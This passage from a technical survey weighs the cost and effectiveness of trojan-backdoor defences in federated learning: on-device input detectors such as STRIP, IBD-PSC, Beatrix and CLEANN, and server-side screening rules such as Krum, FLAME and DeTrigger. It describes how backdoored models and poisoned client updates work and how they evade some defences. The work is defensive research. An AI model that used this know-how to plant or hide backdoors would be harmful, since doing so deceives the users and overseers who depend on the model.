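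A small image classifier takes up very little of a phone's 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory. Microcontrollers, the chips found in sensors and household appliances, often have less than one megabyte of working memory. Gao and colleagues used a traffic-sign network with 276,587 parameters, which would take 277 kilobytes at one byte each. Its largest layers each output 16,384 values, and a forward pass has to hold about three such outputs at once, which takes another 49 kilobytes. The network could run on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of working memory, especially if the parameters stayed in the chip's permanent storage.

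Eleven copies in one batch would need about 540 kilobytes for the feature maps alone, so this chip would have to process them one at a time. One pass through the network takes about 41 million multiplications. Assuming the chip does 100 million a second, a prediction would take 0.4 seconds and STRIP would take 4.5 seconds. A sensor that takes one picture an hour could wait that long, but its battery would still have to power eleven times as much computation for each picture.

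### Why gradients are harder

SentiNet, Februus and trigger reconstruction need gradients, which many small devices cannot compute with the software that runs their models. TensorRT and similar programs gain much of their speed by preparing a model for forward passes only. On the Jetson, STRIP could use the 6.2 ms version of the fruit-detection network, but a trigger search would have to use PyTorch.

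Computing gradients also takes more memory, because a full backward pass uses the stored outputs of all the layers. In the traffic-sign network, the 19 main convolutional layers produce 188,416 values per image. At the usual four bytes each, these take up 754 kilobytes, about 15 times as much as the one-byte forward pass needs. A batch of 32 images takes 24 megabytes, which a phone can easily hold, but the microcontroller in the example couldn't hold even one image's values. Februus needs less because its backward pass is short.

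Quantisation, which stores each of a model's numbers in a few bits, also makes the search harder, because rounding turns a smooth function into one that is flat between jumps. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so it gives the search no direction. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) describes a related problem in on-device training, where rounding can erase small parameter updates. The remedy is to accumulate the updates in a second, full-precision copy of the model.

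A client could also search for triggers in an unrounded copy of the model. For the traffic-sign network, this copy would take up 1.1 megabytes instead of 277 kilobytes. However, the client would be testing a slightly different model from the one it uses, and might miss a trojan that works only after rounding.

A client can estimate gradients with forward passes alone by changing one number at a time and observing the output. The mask and pattern for a 32 × 32 colour image contain 4,096 numbers, so each image would need 4,096 extra forward passes at every step, while a backward pass takes about as much computation as two. Changing many numbers at random in each pass requires fewer passes but gives a much noisier estimate.

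### Whether a client that can train can also detect trojans

A client that trains the shared model can already compute gradients, but it may not have the resources to run detection at inference time. Production systems train only while a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes Google's system for Android, which stops training and frees the memory as soon as any of these conditions ends. The owner needs predictions while using the phone, when it is not idle and often not charging.

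Training also takes little computation per phone. Google's next-word model learned from 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million users, an average of 400 sentences each. At three forward passes per sentence, training takes 1,200 passes per user in total. STRIP adds 1,200 passes after 120 predictions, and a trigger search for 43 classes takes about a thousand times as many passes as training. This compares only the number of passes, since the time per pass differs between networks.

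Even these small jobs often fail. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.5 million phones were available at some point while Google trained a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days. About 15 million of them received work, and 6.5 million of those never completed any, for reasons such as the phone being unplugged. A trigger search lasting hours would fail more often unless it saved its progress.

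Researchers disagree on what limits federated training. *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024) emphasises data transmission. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues find that computation and memory have become the main bottleneck for training large models on phones. They write that current systems can reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that Apple's and Meta's systems face similar restrictions on when devices can train. The main limit probably depends on model size. A detector that runs entirely on the client sends no data, so its constraints are computation and memory.

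Google has since moved some of its keyboard training off the phone. In the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and servers compute the gradients. The phones still wait for Wi-Fi, a charger and sufficient battery, but they no longer train, so training cannot be used as evidence that they could run a detector.

The objection is stronger for work that can wait. Bonawitz and colleagues' system can also schedule evaluation jobs, which test a model on local data. A similar job could set STRIP's threshold overnight. At 30 ms per pass, the 20,000 passes for 2,000 clean images would take ten minutes. A phone could also save the day's inputs and check them while charging. A warning the next morning would still be useful for a photo app, but it would be too late for a car responding to a road sign.

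### When a trigger search takes less computation

The 1,238,400 passes for 43 classes take about 10.3 hours at 30 ms each. A phone running 40% slower because of heat would need about 17 hours. At about 13 watts, the Jetson's power draw in PyTorch, the search would use 134 watt-hours, about seven times the capacity of the phone battery in the earlier example. Each class takes only about 14 minutes, so the client could spread the work over several nights.

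Compared with STRIP's ten extra passes per input, the search breaks even after

1,238,400 / 10 = 123,840 predictions

A phone that classifies 1,000 images a day would take about four months to reach that number. This estimate ignores the small amount of computation needed to compare inputs with a recovered trigger.

A client has to repeat the search for each new model it uses. Phones do not normally make live predictions with a model still in training, so they need a new search only for each released version. If they used the model from every round, the search could not keep up. Rounds for Google's next-word model took two to three minutes, so 200 to 300 of them would pass during one search.

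Faster training could shorten the time between releases and make searching less worthwhile. Daly and colleagues trained an English keyboard model in three weeks with the new system, compared with two months for the previous production model. If a traffic-sign model were released after each training run, the same change from two months to three weeks would raise the break-even point from about 2,100 predictions a day to about 5,900.

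Software can change the break-even point further. On the Jetson, the search would run in PyTorch at 29 ms per pass, while STRIP could use the 6.2 ms version. Based on total time instead of the number of passes, the break-even point would be about 580,000 predictions.

A shorter search breaks even sooner. If K-Arm's pre-screening left only five of the 43 classes, completing their searches would take 144,860 passes, or about 72 minutes, and would break even after 14,486 predictions. Very small models take even less time. Lee and colleagues' timings for a federated round with 50 clients imply that Neural Cleanse took about 3.6 seconds per model on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. Most of their experiments used a network with two convolutional layers. A client a hundred times slower would need about six minutes and could easily run the search while charging.

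### Setting a threshold with local data

STRIP also needs clean images to set its threshold, and the right value varies a lot between models. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the thresholds in Gao and colleagues' experiments ranged from 0.024 bits for a digit model to 0.38 bits for a CIFAR-10 model. Another CIFAR-10 model, trained with a different trigger, had a threshold of 0.28 bits. A client that received this second model but kept the 0.38 threshold would wrongly flag about 2.5% of clean images instead of 1%.

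Many clients have little data for setting a threshold. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025), a case study from Apple, describes devices that collect training examples from their user's explicit feedback. When Apple checked whether enough devices could take part, it counted every device with at least one valid example. Training can combine small contributions from many devices, but a client that sets its threshold alone has only its own images to use.

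The uncertainty follows from the number of images. If the clean scores have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the client estimates the mean and standard deviation from n images, the standard error of the threshold is about

s × √((1 + z²/2) / n)

where z is 2.33 for a false rejection rate of 1%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.013 with 2,000 images and 0.08 with 50. An error of 0.08 in either direction would change the false rejection rate from 1% to about 0.5% or 2%.

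Saving images that are too similar causes more detection errors than saving too few. Suppose a client's saved images all show similar scenes, with a mean score of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The client would set its threshold at 0.75. If its later inputs were as varied as the CIFAR-10 images, about 23% of clean inputs would fall below that threshold. Collecting more images of the same scenes wouldn't help. If the saved images instead had unusually low scores, the client would raise few false alarms but miss more trojaned inputs.

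The images must also be free of triggers. If two of 50 CIFAR-10 images contained a trigger and scored zero, they would lower the mean and widen the spread, which would reduce the threshold from 0.27 to about 0.12. STRIP would still catch a strong trojan, because its triggered inputs score almost zero, but it could miss a weaker one.

The server could send a standard set of clean images with each model version, or calculate the threshold itself. Either would solve the shortage of images, but the threshold would suit the server's images better than the client's. Clients could also pool their scores. Apple's Federated Statistics system already collects histograms from devices, and a histogram of entropy scores would give a threshold based on many users. A client with unusual inputs would still get too many or too few alarms, and malicious clients could submit false scores.

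Some checks need no images. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test that takes very little computation and looks for traces of a trojan in the parameters of the model's final layer. The paper reports perfect detection on commonly used datasets, from experiments with over 700 models. However, a malicious client could try to train its trojan without leaving such traces.

### Sending inputs to a stronger machine

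A client that cannot run a detector could send its inputs to a machine that can. With a good connection, this may be faster than running the detector on the device. *RobustEdge* (2023) gives a Wi-Fi delay of 3.5 ms for small images sent from a Raspberry Pi 4. Adding the 6.1 ms that STRIP took on a data-centre card gives about 10 ms, compared with 330 ms for eleven sequential passes on the device in the illustration. RobustEdge instead runs a small detector on the Raspberry Pi to reject adversarial examples, so that only ordinary images go to a classifier in the cloud. This detector was not built to find trojans, so it cannot replace STRIP.

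An uncompressed colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains about 150 kilobytes. Sending it to a remote detector at 10 megabits per second takes 120 ms, which is longer than the time available for a frame. Compression would shorten this but might alter a faint trigger. If the connection fails, the client has to accept inputs unchecked or stop making predictions, so an attacker who can jam the connection could prevent detection.

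A hospital can send images to its own server without letting them leave the building. A phone user would lose more privacy, because the other machine would receive every picture the phone classifies, and federated learning exists largely to avoid such transfers. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server, reduce the risk by hiding data from the server's operator and letting outsiders verify which program is running. Apple, Google and Meta already use them or similar technology to run large language models for phones, and Google's new keyboard training also relies on them. Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of these environments has known security limitations.

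The servers also cost money. If a million phones each sent 1,000 images a day, STRIP would need ten billion extra passes daily. At 5,000 passes a second each, about 23 graphics cards would have to run around the clock, with more needed at peak times. A client that trusts such a server with all its inputs could also get its predictions from it, and would then need its own copy of the model only when offline.

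## Detectors designed for small devices

On the device in the earlier illustration, STRIP takes more than three times as long as a camera frame allows. A detector can save time by running the model less often, reusing values already computed for the ordinary prediction, reserving the full check for doubtful inputs, or running on a custom chip. Each method has a drawback, usually that it needs clean data, uses more memory or catches fewer kinds of trigger.

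### Amplifying the model instead of the image

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, leave the input as it is and alter the model. Their method uses batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers have after each convolution. Such a layer turns a feature value a into

b = γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes every output of the layer 1.5 times as large. After enough layers of this, the model loses confidence in its answers for clean images but still confidently assigns triggered ones to the target class. Hou and colleagues' explanation is that the target class of a trojaned model covers a wider range of feature values than the others, so images with very large values end up there.

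IBD-PSC has four steps.

1. Amplify the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Prepare five altered models, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
3. Classify each input with the original model, then average the confidence that the five altered models have in the same label.
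4. Flag the input if the average is above 0.9.

This takes six forward passes per input, compared with 11 for STRIP. On a ResNet-18, which has 20 batch normalisation layers, the first step takes at most 2,000 passes per model version.

Hou and colleagues ran the altered models in parallel on separate machines and describe the added time as negligible. They acknowledge that memory multiplied by time grows fivefold. A phone that runs the original and the five altered models one after another needs about 180 ms per input at 30 ms per pass. A client could reduce this by computing the early layers only once, since they are the same in all six models. If k is 10, the altered models differ from the original only in their last 10 to 14 layers. Recomputing those takes 60 layers instead of 100, or about three passes instead of five if all layers need equal computation. The client also needs to store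 only one copy of the model, because it can multiply the layer outputs by 1.5 during each pass.

Across seven attacks, IBD-PSC had an average AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.969 on German traffic signs. The paper lists an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, but SCALE-UP's seven listed scores average 0.874, so IBD-PSC's improvement over it is smaller than the listed average implies. On MobileNet, a network designed for phones, IBD-PSC had an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.970 against four attacks on CIFAR-10.

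False alarms are a bigger problem. On models without a trojan, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 6% to 7% of traffic signs. On a model with a WaNet trojan, it flagged 69% of clean images from the target class, compared with 8% of those from other classes, so the user would lose most legitimate images of the target class.

Uneven training data, which is common in federations, leads to more missed trojans and more false alarms. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, reports that IBD-PSC caught 99.4% of samples with a patch trigger and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean ones when the classes were balanced. At an imbalance ratio of 10, it caught 91.2% and wrongly flagged 14.1%, and at a ratio of 200, it caught 51.7% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. IBD-PSC also requires batch normalisation, which most transformers do not use.

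### Statistics of the model's own features

A detector can avoid extra passes by examining the feature maps from the ordinary prediction. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines which features occur together. A trojaned model may classify a stop sign with a trigger as a speed-limit sign, but the image's combination of features differs from that of a real speed-limit sign.

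Beatrix measures these combinations with a Gram matrix. If vᵢ(s) is the value of feature map i at position s, each entry is

G(i, j) = sum over all positions s of vᵢ(s) × vⱼ(s)

Higher-order versions raise the values to a power p before multiplying and take the pth root of the sum, which gives strong activations more weight. With n feature maps and orders 1 to P, this produces n(n + 1)P/2 distinct numbers per image. For each class, Beatrix computes the median of each number over a set of clean images and the median distance from that median. It then checks whether each of a new input's numbers lies within ten such distances of the median for the predicted class. The score is the relative amount by which the numbers fall outside this range, averaged over all of them, with those inside counted as zero.

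The added computation is small. For a layer with 64 feature maps of 8 × 8 values, computing the matrices of the first four orders takes about 530,000 multiplications, little more than 1% of a pass through the small traffic-sign network that Gao and colleagues used for STRIP. Storage is a bigger problem. Four orders give 8,320 numbers per image, and keeping two statistics for each across 43 classes takes about 716,000 numbers, 2.6 times the network's parameter count. A layer with 512 feature maps would need 45 million, or about 180 megabytes at four bytes each. The client can keep most of these in permanent storage and load only those for the predicted class into memory.

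Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class, or 1,290 images for 43 classes, so the server would probably have to compute the statistics and send them with each model version.

On an RTX 3090, Beatrix took 0.035 ms per image, compared with 40 ms for STRIP and 110 ms for SentiNet. The Beatrix figure probably excludes the forward pass, which is reasonable for measuring added delay because the client runs that pass anyway.

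Beatrix's main advantage is in detecting triggers that differ from image to image. On traffic signs, it caught 99.8% of inputs with such triggers, while STRIP caught 23.0% and SentiNet caught none. Half of the test images were clean, so Beatrix's precision of 99.8% implies a false rejection rate of about 0.2%. For fixed triggers, its precision of 96.4% implies a rate of about 3.7%. Beatrix did worse on text. At a false rejection rate of 5%, it missed 10.2% of comments in which the attacker had replaced letters with lookalikes, and 24.8% of those in which the trigger was a machine-written sentence.

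*TED++* (2025) examines features layer by layer. For language models, *SpecGuard* (2026) logs the decisions made during speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. SpecGuard needs no further pass through the large model, but this saving applies only if the client already uses speculative decoding. Otherwise, the client also needs memory for the drafting model.

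### CLEANN's dictionaries of clean patches

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector designed together with the hardware that runs it. The detector learns to rebuild clean data from a limited set of building blocks and treats whatever it cannot rebuild as a possible trigger. One analyser examines the image and another the features in the network's second-to-last layer.

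The image analyser has four steps.

1. Cut the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, or 8 × 8 for larger images, and apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes each patch as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. Triggers often contain more fine patterns than natural images.
2. Approximate each patch by combining at most five entries from a dictionary of 1,000, built from clean patches.
3. Mark the patches with an unusually large approximation error.
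4. Remove small isolated marks, restore the shape of the larger ones and suppress the marked areas before the image enters the network.

The second step, sparse recovery, takes a patch x and a dictionary D and looks for coefficients v, at most five of them non-zero, that make ‖x − Dv‖ small. The algorithm picks the dictionary entry most similar to x, subtracts the best fit, and repeats this with the remainder. The feature analyser does the same with 50 to 80 entries and passes the rebuilt features to the rest of the network, which can then often recover the original class.

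The third step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often values can fall far from their mean, whatever their distribution. If e is the error of a patch, m the mean error on clean data and Σ its covariance, CLEANN marks the patch when

(e − m)Σ⁻¹(e − m)ᵀ > ε²

With enough clean data, this happens for at most a share d/ε² of clean patches, where d is the number of values in e. An image with K × K patches therefore has a false rejection rate of at most

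1 − (1 − d/ε²)^(K × K)

To keep the false alarm rate below 1% for an image with 64 patches, the limit per patch has to be about 0.016%. Because the inequality has to hold for every distribution, a threshold set this way will usually raise fewer false alarms than the limit allows and miss more triggers than necessary.

Setting up the defence for traffic signs required 430 unlabelled clean images and about 11 seconds on a Titan Xp desktop graphics card. Nearly all of that time went into building the feature dictionary, which a federated client would have to rebuild for each model version. The image dictionary does not depend on the model, so the client could keep it.

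| Task and trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy lost | Original class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small square | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1 points | 98.7% |
| Traffic signs, small square | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 94.7% |
| Traffic signs, Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.4 points | 83.5% |
| Faces, large square | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.8 points | 70.1% |
| Faces, watermark | 58.6% | 0.0% | 2.0 points | 41.4% |

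The first three rows use BadNets and the last two use TrojanNN, an attack that computes a trigger to activate chosen neurons and then adjusts the model's parameters. All five triggers are fixed patterns that work on any image. The experiments did not cover warping, triggers that vary between images or source-class-specific trojans, so the results are hard to compare with those of Beatrix and IBD-PSC. For faces, the image analyser used different thresholds for the square and watermark triggers, although a client would not know which trigger to expect.

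### A chip for sparse recovery

For traffic signs, searching CLEANN's two dictionaries takes about 18 million multiplications, less than half of one pass through the network in the STRIP example. Even so, CLEANN was slower than STRIP on ordinary processors. Processing one image at a time, it took 91 ms per image (11 images a second) on the CPU of a Jetson TX2, an embedded board, and 36 ms (28 a second) on the Titan Xp. STRIP's ten copies took about 6 ms on an older data-centre card. The networks and software differed, but CLEANN was probably slower mainly because sparse recovery has to choose its dictionary entries one after another, which leaves most of a graphics card idle.

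Javaheripi and colleagues therefore built the defence on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The FPGA version performed sparse recovery up to 10 times faster than their CPU version and up to 18 times faster than their GPU version. The other steps limit the overall gain. If sparse recovery took 90% of the 91 ms and became 10 times faster, the whole check would take about 17 ms.

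The energy savings are less certain. The researchers report that the FPGA processed far more images per second per watt than the Jetson, a server CPU or the Titan Xp. However, they give these results only relative to the Titan Xp, and they estimated the FPGA's power using design software. If the Jetson draws 10 watts, each check would use about 0.9 joules, similar to the earlier estimate of 0.84 joules for STRIP on a newer board.

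A hospital or a car manufacturer could add such a chip, but an app developer cannot add one to its users' phones. The neural processors in phones are built for forward passes, so they suit IBD-PSC's repeated passes better than CLEANN's sequential search. The FPGA design used as much parallelism as would fit on a Xilinx VCU108 development board, so a smaller and cheaper chip would be slower.

### Quantised models

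*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences on two datasets, using models with 32-bit and 8-bit parameters. At 32 bits, only Neural Cleanse detected the trojans, and it did so on both datasets. At 8 bits, none of the defences detected them, although the trojans still worked more than 90% of the time.

The drop is weak evidence about detectors that check inputs, because it is based on two detections by one method, and the other four defences had already failed at full precision. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which rounding disrupts, whereas IBD-PSC and Beatrix need only forward passes. Quantisation could still cause problems for both. An 8-bit format covers a fixed range of values, so some outputs may be cut off when IBD-PSC amplifies them by 1.5. Beatrix's ranges would have to come from the quantised model, because rounding shifts the features.

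### A cheap test before an expensive one

K-Arm saves time by ruling out most classes before it searches for triggers, and a client can screen inputs in a similar way. If a first test takes c₁ forward passes and sends a share f of inputs to a second test that takes c₂, the average extra computation per input is

c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose a detector runs a one-pass test on every input and a ten-pass test on the 5% that the first test selects. The second test adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 passes on average, so detection takes 1.5 extra passes per input, compared with ten if every input went straight to the second test. At 30 ms per pass, an average prediction takes 75 ms, including the ordinary pass.

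The worst case becomes slightly slower, because a doubtful input needs 12 passes, or 360 ms, compared with 330 ms for the ten-pass test alone. Doubtful inputs also tend to come in runs, since a car approaching an unusual sign films it in many consecutive frames. An attacker could show the camera doubtful images to slow the device down and drain its battery.

*IDEA* (2026) uses two tests to protect agents that use screenshots to operate a computer. The first reuses the encoded screenshot and takes 0.034 seconds, and the second takes a median of 0.79 seconds. If 5% of steps needed the second test, the tests would add about 0.07 seconds per step on average. The difference between stages is much larger in *Isolate Trigger* (2025), where the first takes 0.27 seconds per traffic sign and the second takes 22.12 seconds. At the same 5% rate, the average would be about 1.4 seconds, but a driver would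 still wait more than 22 seconds for an answer about a doubtful sign. For faces, the stages take 0.53 and 541 seconds, so the average would be about 28 seconds.

The second test can catch only the trojaned inputs that the first test forwards. If the first test forwards 90% of trojaned inputs and the second recognises 99% of those, the system catches 89.1%. Even a perfect second test would raise this only to 90%. The client can make the first test more sensitive, but it will then forward more clean inputs too. If catching 99% of trojaned inputs with the first test meant forwarding 30% of all inputs, the average would rise from 1.5 extra passes per input to four.

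Both tests also have to work on the same triggers. Beatrix would be a fast first test to run before STRIP, but in Ma and colleagues' experiments, STRIP caught only 23.0% of traffic signs with image-specific triggers. STRIP would therefore clear most of the trojaned inputs of this kind that Beatrix had correctly flagged.

CLEANN avoids this problem by rejecting an input if either analyser flags it. Javaheripi and colleagues treat the analysers' errors as independent, so if each missed 10% of trojaned inputs, only 1% would get past both. But a faint trigger might escape both, so the share missed could be as high as 10%. The rule also combines the two analysers' false alarms, and it saves no computation because every clean input goes through both.

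A client can also use a quick check of the model to decide whether to check inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes HTell, which probes the last part of a model with random inputs and took between 12 and 83 ms on four platforms. In tests with two hard-to-detect attacks, it identified 87 of 88 trojaned models and wrongly flagged three of 88 clean ones. A client could run HTell on each new version of the model and turn on input checks only if HTell flags it. As with a trigger search, if HTell missed a trojan, every triggered input would go unchecked.

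## Screening client updates at the server

A server that rejects a malicious update before averaging spares every client the work of looking for the trojan later. In each round, the server receives only M updates, each a list of d numbers, and cannot see the data used to compute them. The simplest defences compare these lists by ordinary arithmetic. Others run each client's model on test images or search it for a trigger, which takes far more computation.

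### Four rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. If five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 to one parameter, the average is 1.96 and the median is 0.2, so the extreme value has almost no effect. The trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates. If the server expects at most m malicious ones, the score of update uᵢ is

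score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over its M − m − 2 nearest neighbours

In Krum, the server applies only the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Krum's condition as 2m + 2 < M, where M is the number of updates and m is the number of malicious ones, so Krum can tolerate at most eight malicious updates out of 20.

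FLTrust compares each update with one the server has made itself. The server trains a copy of the model on a small clean dataset, which gives a reference update u₀. Each client's update gets the weight

tᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between uᵢ and u₀)

The server then rescales all updates to the length of u₀ and takes their weighted average, giving zero weight to any update that points away from the reference. Because of the rescaling, an attacker can't increase its influence by multiplying its update by 100.

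In FLAME, as Fenaux and colleagues describe it, the server groups the updates by direction and drops the outliers. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median and adds random noise to weaken whatever is left of a trojan.

| Rule | What the server compares | What it discards | Steps for M updates of d parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The values of each parameter | All but the middle value | About dM log₂ M |
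| Krum | Distances between whole updates | All but one update | About dM²/2 |
| FLTrust | Each update's direction with a reference | Updates pointing away from the reference, and excess length | About dM, plus training on the server |
| FLAME | The updates' directions with each other | Outlying updates and excess length | About dM²/2 |

### Less work than classifying one image

The median requires sorting M values for each of the d coordinates, and each sort takes about M log₂ M comparisons. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and each distance takes d subtractions, squarings and additions. Papers usually leave out the factor of one half and write the step count as M²d.

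A ResNet-18 for 32 × 32 images has about 11.2 million parameters. Krum compares every pair of updates, and ten updates form 45 pairs, so it takes about 45 × 11.2 million = 504 million steps per round. That is roughly as much arithmetic as classifying one image with the same network, which takes about 560 million multiplications. The median takes about 370 million comparisons. FLTrust takes more because the server also has to train, and training on 100 images five times over is equivalent to 1,500 forward passes.

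In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, aggregation took 0.35 seconds with plain averaging, 0.33 with the median and 0.44 with Krum. Moving Krum's comparisons to an accelerator such as an FPGA could save at most about 0.09 seconds per round, the difference between Krum and plain averaging.

In a large cross-device round with 1,000 updates, Krum compares 499,500 pairs, which takes 5.6 trillion steps, or about as much computation as 10,000 forward passes. The median takes about as much as 200 forward passes. The server may run out of memory before computing time becomes a problem. A server that averages updates can add each one to a running total and then delete it, but Krum and the median need all the updates at once. At four bytes per parameter, 1,000 ResNet-18 updates take up 45 gigabytes.

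*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pairwise comparisons by reducing each update to a short "fingerprint" containing the update's length, the share of that length in each layer, the proportion of values near zero and a few similar statistics. The server flags clients whose fingerprints lie far from the median fingerprint, so the computation grows with dM instead of dM². In tests with 50 to 150 clients, about 80% of the clients it flagged were malicious. But the attacks in these tests were meant to ruin the model's accuracy, for example by reversing the signs of an update. A trojaned update that leaves ordinary accuracy intact may have a much less conspicuous fingerprint.

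These screening rules add no computation on the client, but they can waste training the client has already done. When Krum keeps one update out of ten, it discards the work of the other nine clients, and the federation may need more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

### Results on unevenly distributed data

Dao and colleagues tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and each client had a different mixture of classes. In one attack, malicious clients trained on triggered images whenever the server selected them. In another, they sent scaled-up updates in a single round, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement. The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

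| Rule | Fixed patch, repeated attack | Fixed patch, one round of scaled updates | Optimised trigger, repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | – | 100% |

The trimmed mean and the limit on length stop scaled updates, which stand out, but do little against patient attackers whose updates look ordinary. Krum, by contrast, is weak against scaled updates. Dao and colleagues explain that these updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, which gave them low scores. None of these rules is a safe choice when the type of attack is unknown.

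The last column shows an attack called IBA, in which the malicious clients train a second network to generate the trigger. The attack succeeds only partly because the server fails to reject malicious updates. The generated patterns already worked on up to 60% of test images before any poisoning, because they exploited features the model had learned from honest clients, and rejecting updates cannot remove that weakness.

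FLAME performed surprisingly badly. Against the fixed patch, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and just 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have done better, since one in ten was malicious. In rounds with no attacker, FLAME rejected 39.3% of the updates. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting divided by writer, it caught 69.4% of the malicious updates that used the fixed patch, but 86.5% of the updates it rejected came from honest clients.

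Multi-Krum caught 83% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack's success rate to 12.2%. But the test gave the server the exact number of malicious updates in each round. A real server would have to rely on an estimate, and too high an estimate would make it discard honest clients' updates in every round.

These errors all occur because clients hold different data, so honest updates point in different directions and a client with unusual data looks like an attacker. The median also handles rare classes poorly. If only two clients in ten have pictures of a rare class, the middle value of a parameter will usually not reflect what they learned. In a comparison without any attack, the median lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 54.1%. Krum lowered it to 68.2%, while the limit on update length lowered it by only 1.5 percentage points.

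*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) raises the same objection for cars that learn to recognise road conditions. Vehicles drive in different places and weather, so their honest updates vary widely, and the paper lists this as a weakness of both the median and FLAME. FedTrident instead rates each client over many rounds, excludes those whose ratings fall too low, and removes their earlier contributions from the model. The experiments use mislabelled data without triggers, so they do not show how well the method would find trojans. The ratings also require clients to take part repeatedly, so they suit a group of ten hospitals better than a population of phones that mostly take part once.

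FLTrust does not appear in the table because Dao and colleagues assume a server without clean data. They argue that collecting such data conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. The conflict seems mild for traffic signs, which anyone can photograph, and serious for medical records or private messages. In tests with German traffic signs, Lee and colleagues found that FLTrust lowered the attack's success only slightly and made the model less accurate.

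### Searching every update for a trigger

Trigger reconstruction looks for the trojan itself, so unusual but honest data should matter less, but it is slow. In the K-Arm experiments, Neural Cleanse took 624 seconds per five-class TrojAI model. At that speed, scanning ten updates takes 1.7 hours, and doing so for 100 rounds takes 173 hours. Dao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds before the attack began, and scanning ten updates in each of those rounds would take 144 days on one graphics card. Ten cards could finish each round's scans in about ten minutes, but the server's owner would pay for the same amount of computation.

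These figures depend heavily on the network. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which used small networks and a newer card, Neural Cleanse took 3.6 seconds per model. At that rate, screening ten updates would take 36 seconds, and 100 rounds of ten updates would take about an hour.

The server could instead wait and scan the finished model once. But it could not learn from that scan which client to exclude, and the attacker could return in the next training run. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* that finding a trojan after training makes all the earlier work useless. That overstates the loss, because methods such as FeatureRE can repair some trojaned models.

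### How DeTrigger shortens the search

DeTrigger, by Lee and colleagues, replaces the long optimisation with a few gradient calculations. It is based on the idea that a trojaned model's gradients already contain an outline of the trigger. In a first test with handwritten digits, the researchers calculated how changes to each pixel would affect the predictions of five benign and five trojaned models, averaging the results over ten clean images. The trigger, four white bars in the top-left corner, was visible in the averages from the trojaned models but not in those from the benign ones.

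The full method has seven steps.

1. The server runs each client's model on a small set of clean images that covers all the classes. For every possible target class, it computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels.
2. It keeps only the gradient values that push the prediction towards the target class and averages them over the images. Features of individual images tend to cancel out, while the trigger remains.
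3. It rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the pixels above 0.5 as a candidate trigger. It then pastes the candidate onto the images and repeats the calculation to sharpen it.
4. It measures how compact each candidate is and marks models with unusually compact ones as suspicious.
5. It stamps the candidate onto clean images and checks whether the suspicious model changes its predictions to the target class. If not, the model is cleared.
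6. It tries each confirmed trigger on the remaining models too, in case an attacker escaped the fourth step.
7. It removes the parameters that respond most to the trigger from the trojaned models and averages all the models.

During the first step, the server also divides the model's class scores by a "temperature" of 5 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the prediction less confident. Lee and colleagues found that moderately higher temperatures gave clearer triggers, and suggest that a less confident prediction lies closer to the boundary where the trojan takes effect.

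The fourth step measures compactness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = sum over i, j of |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

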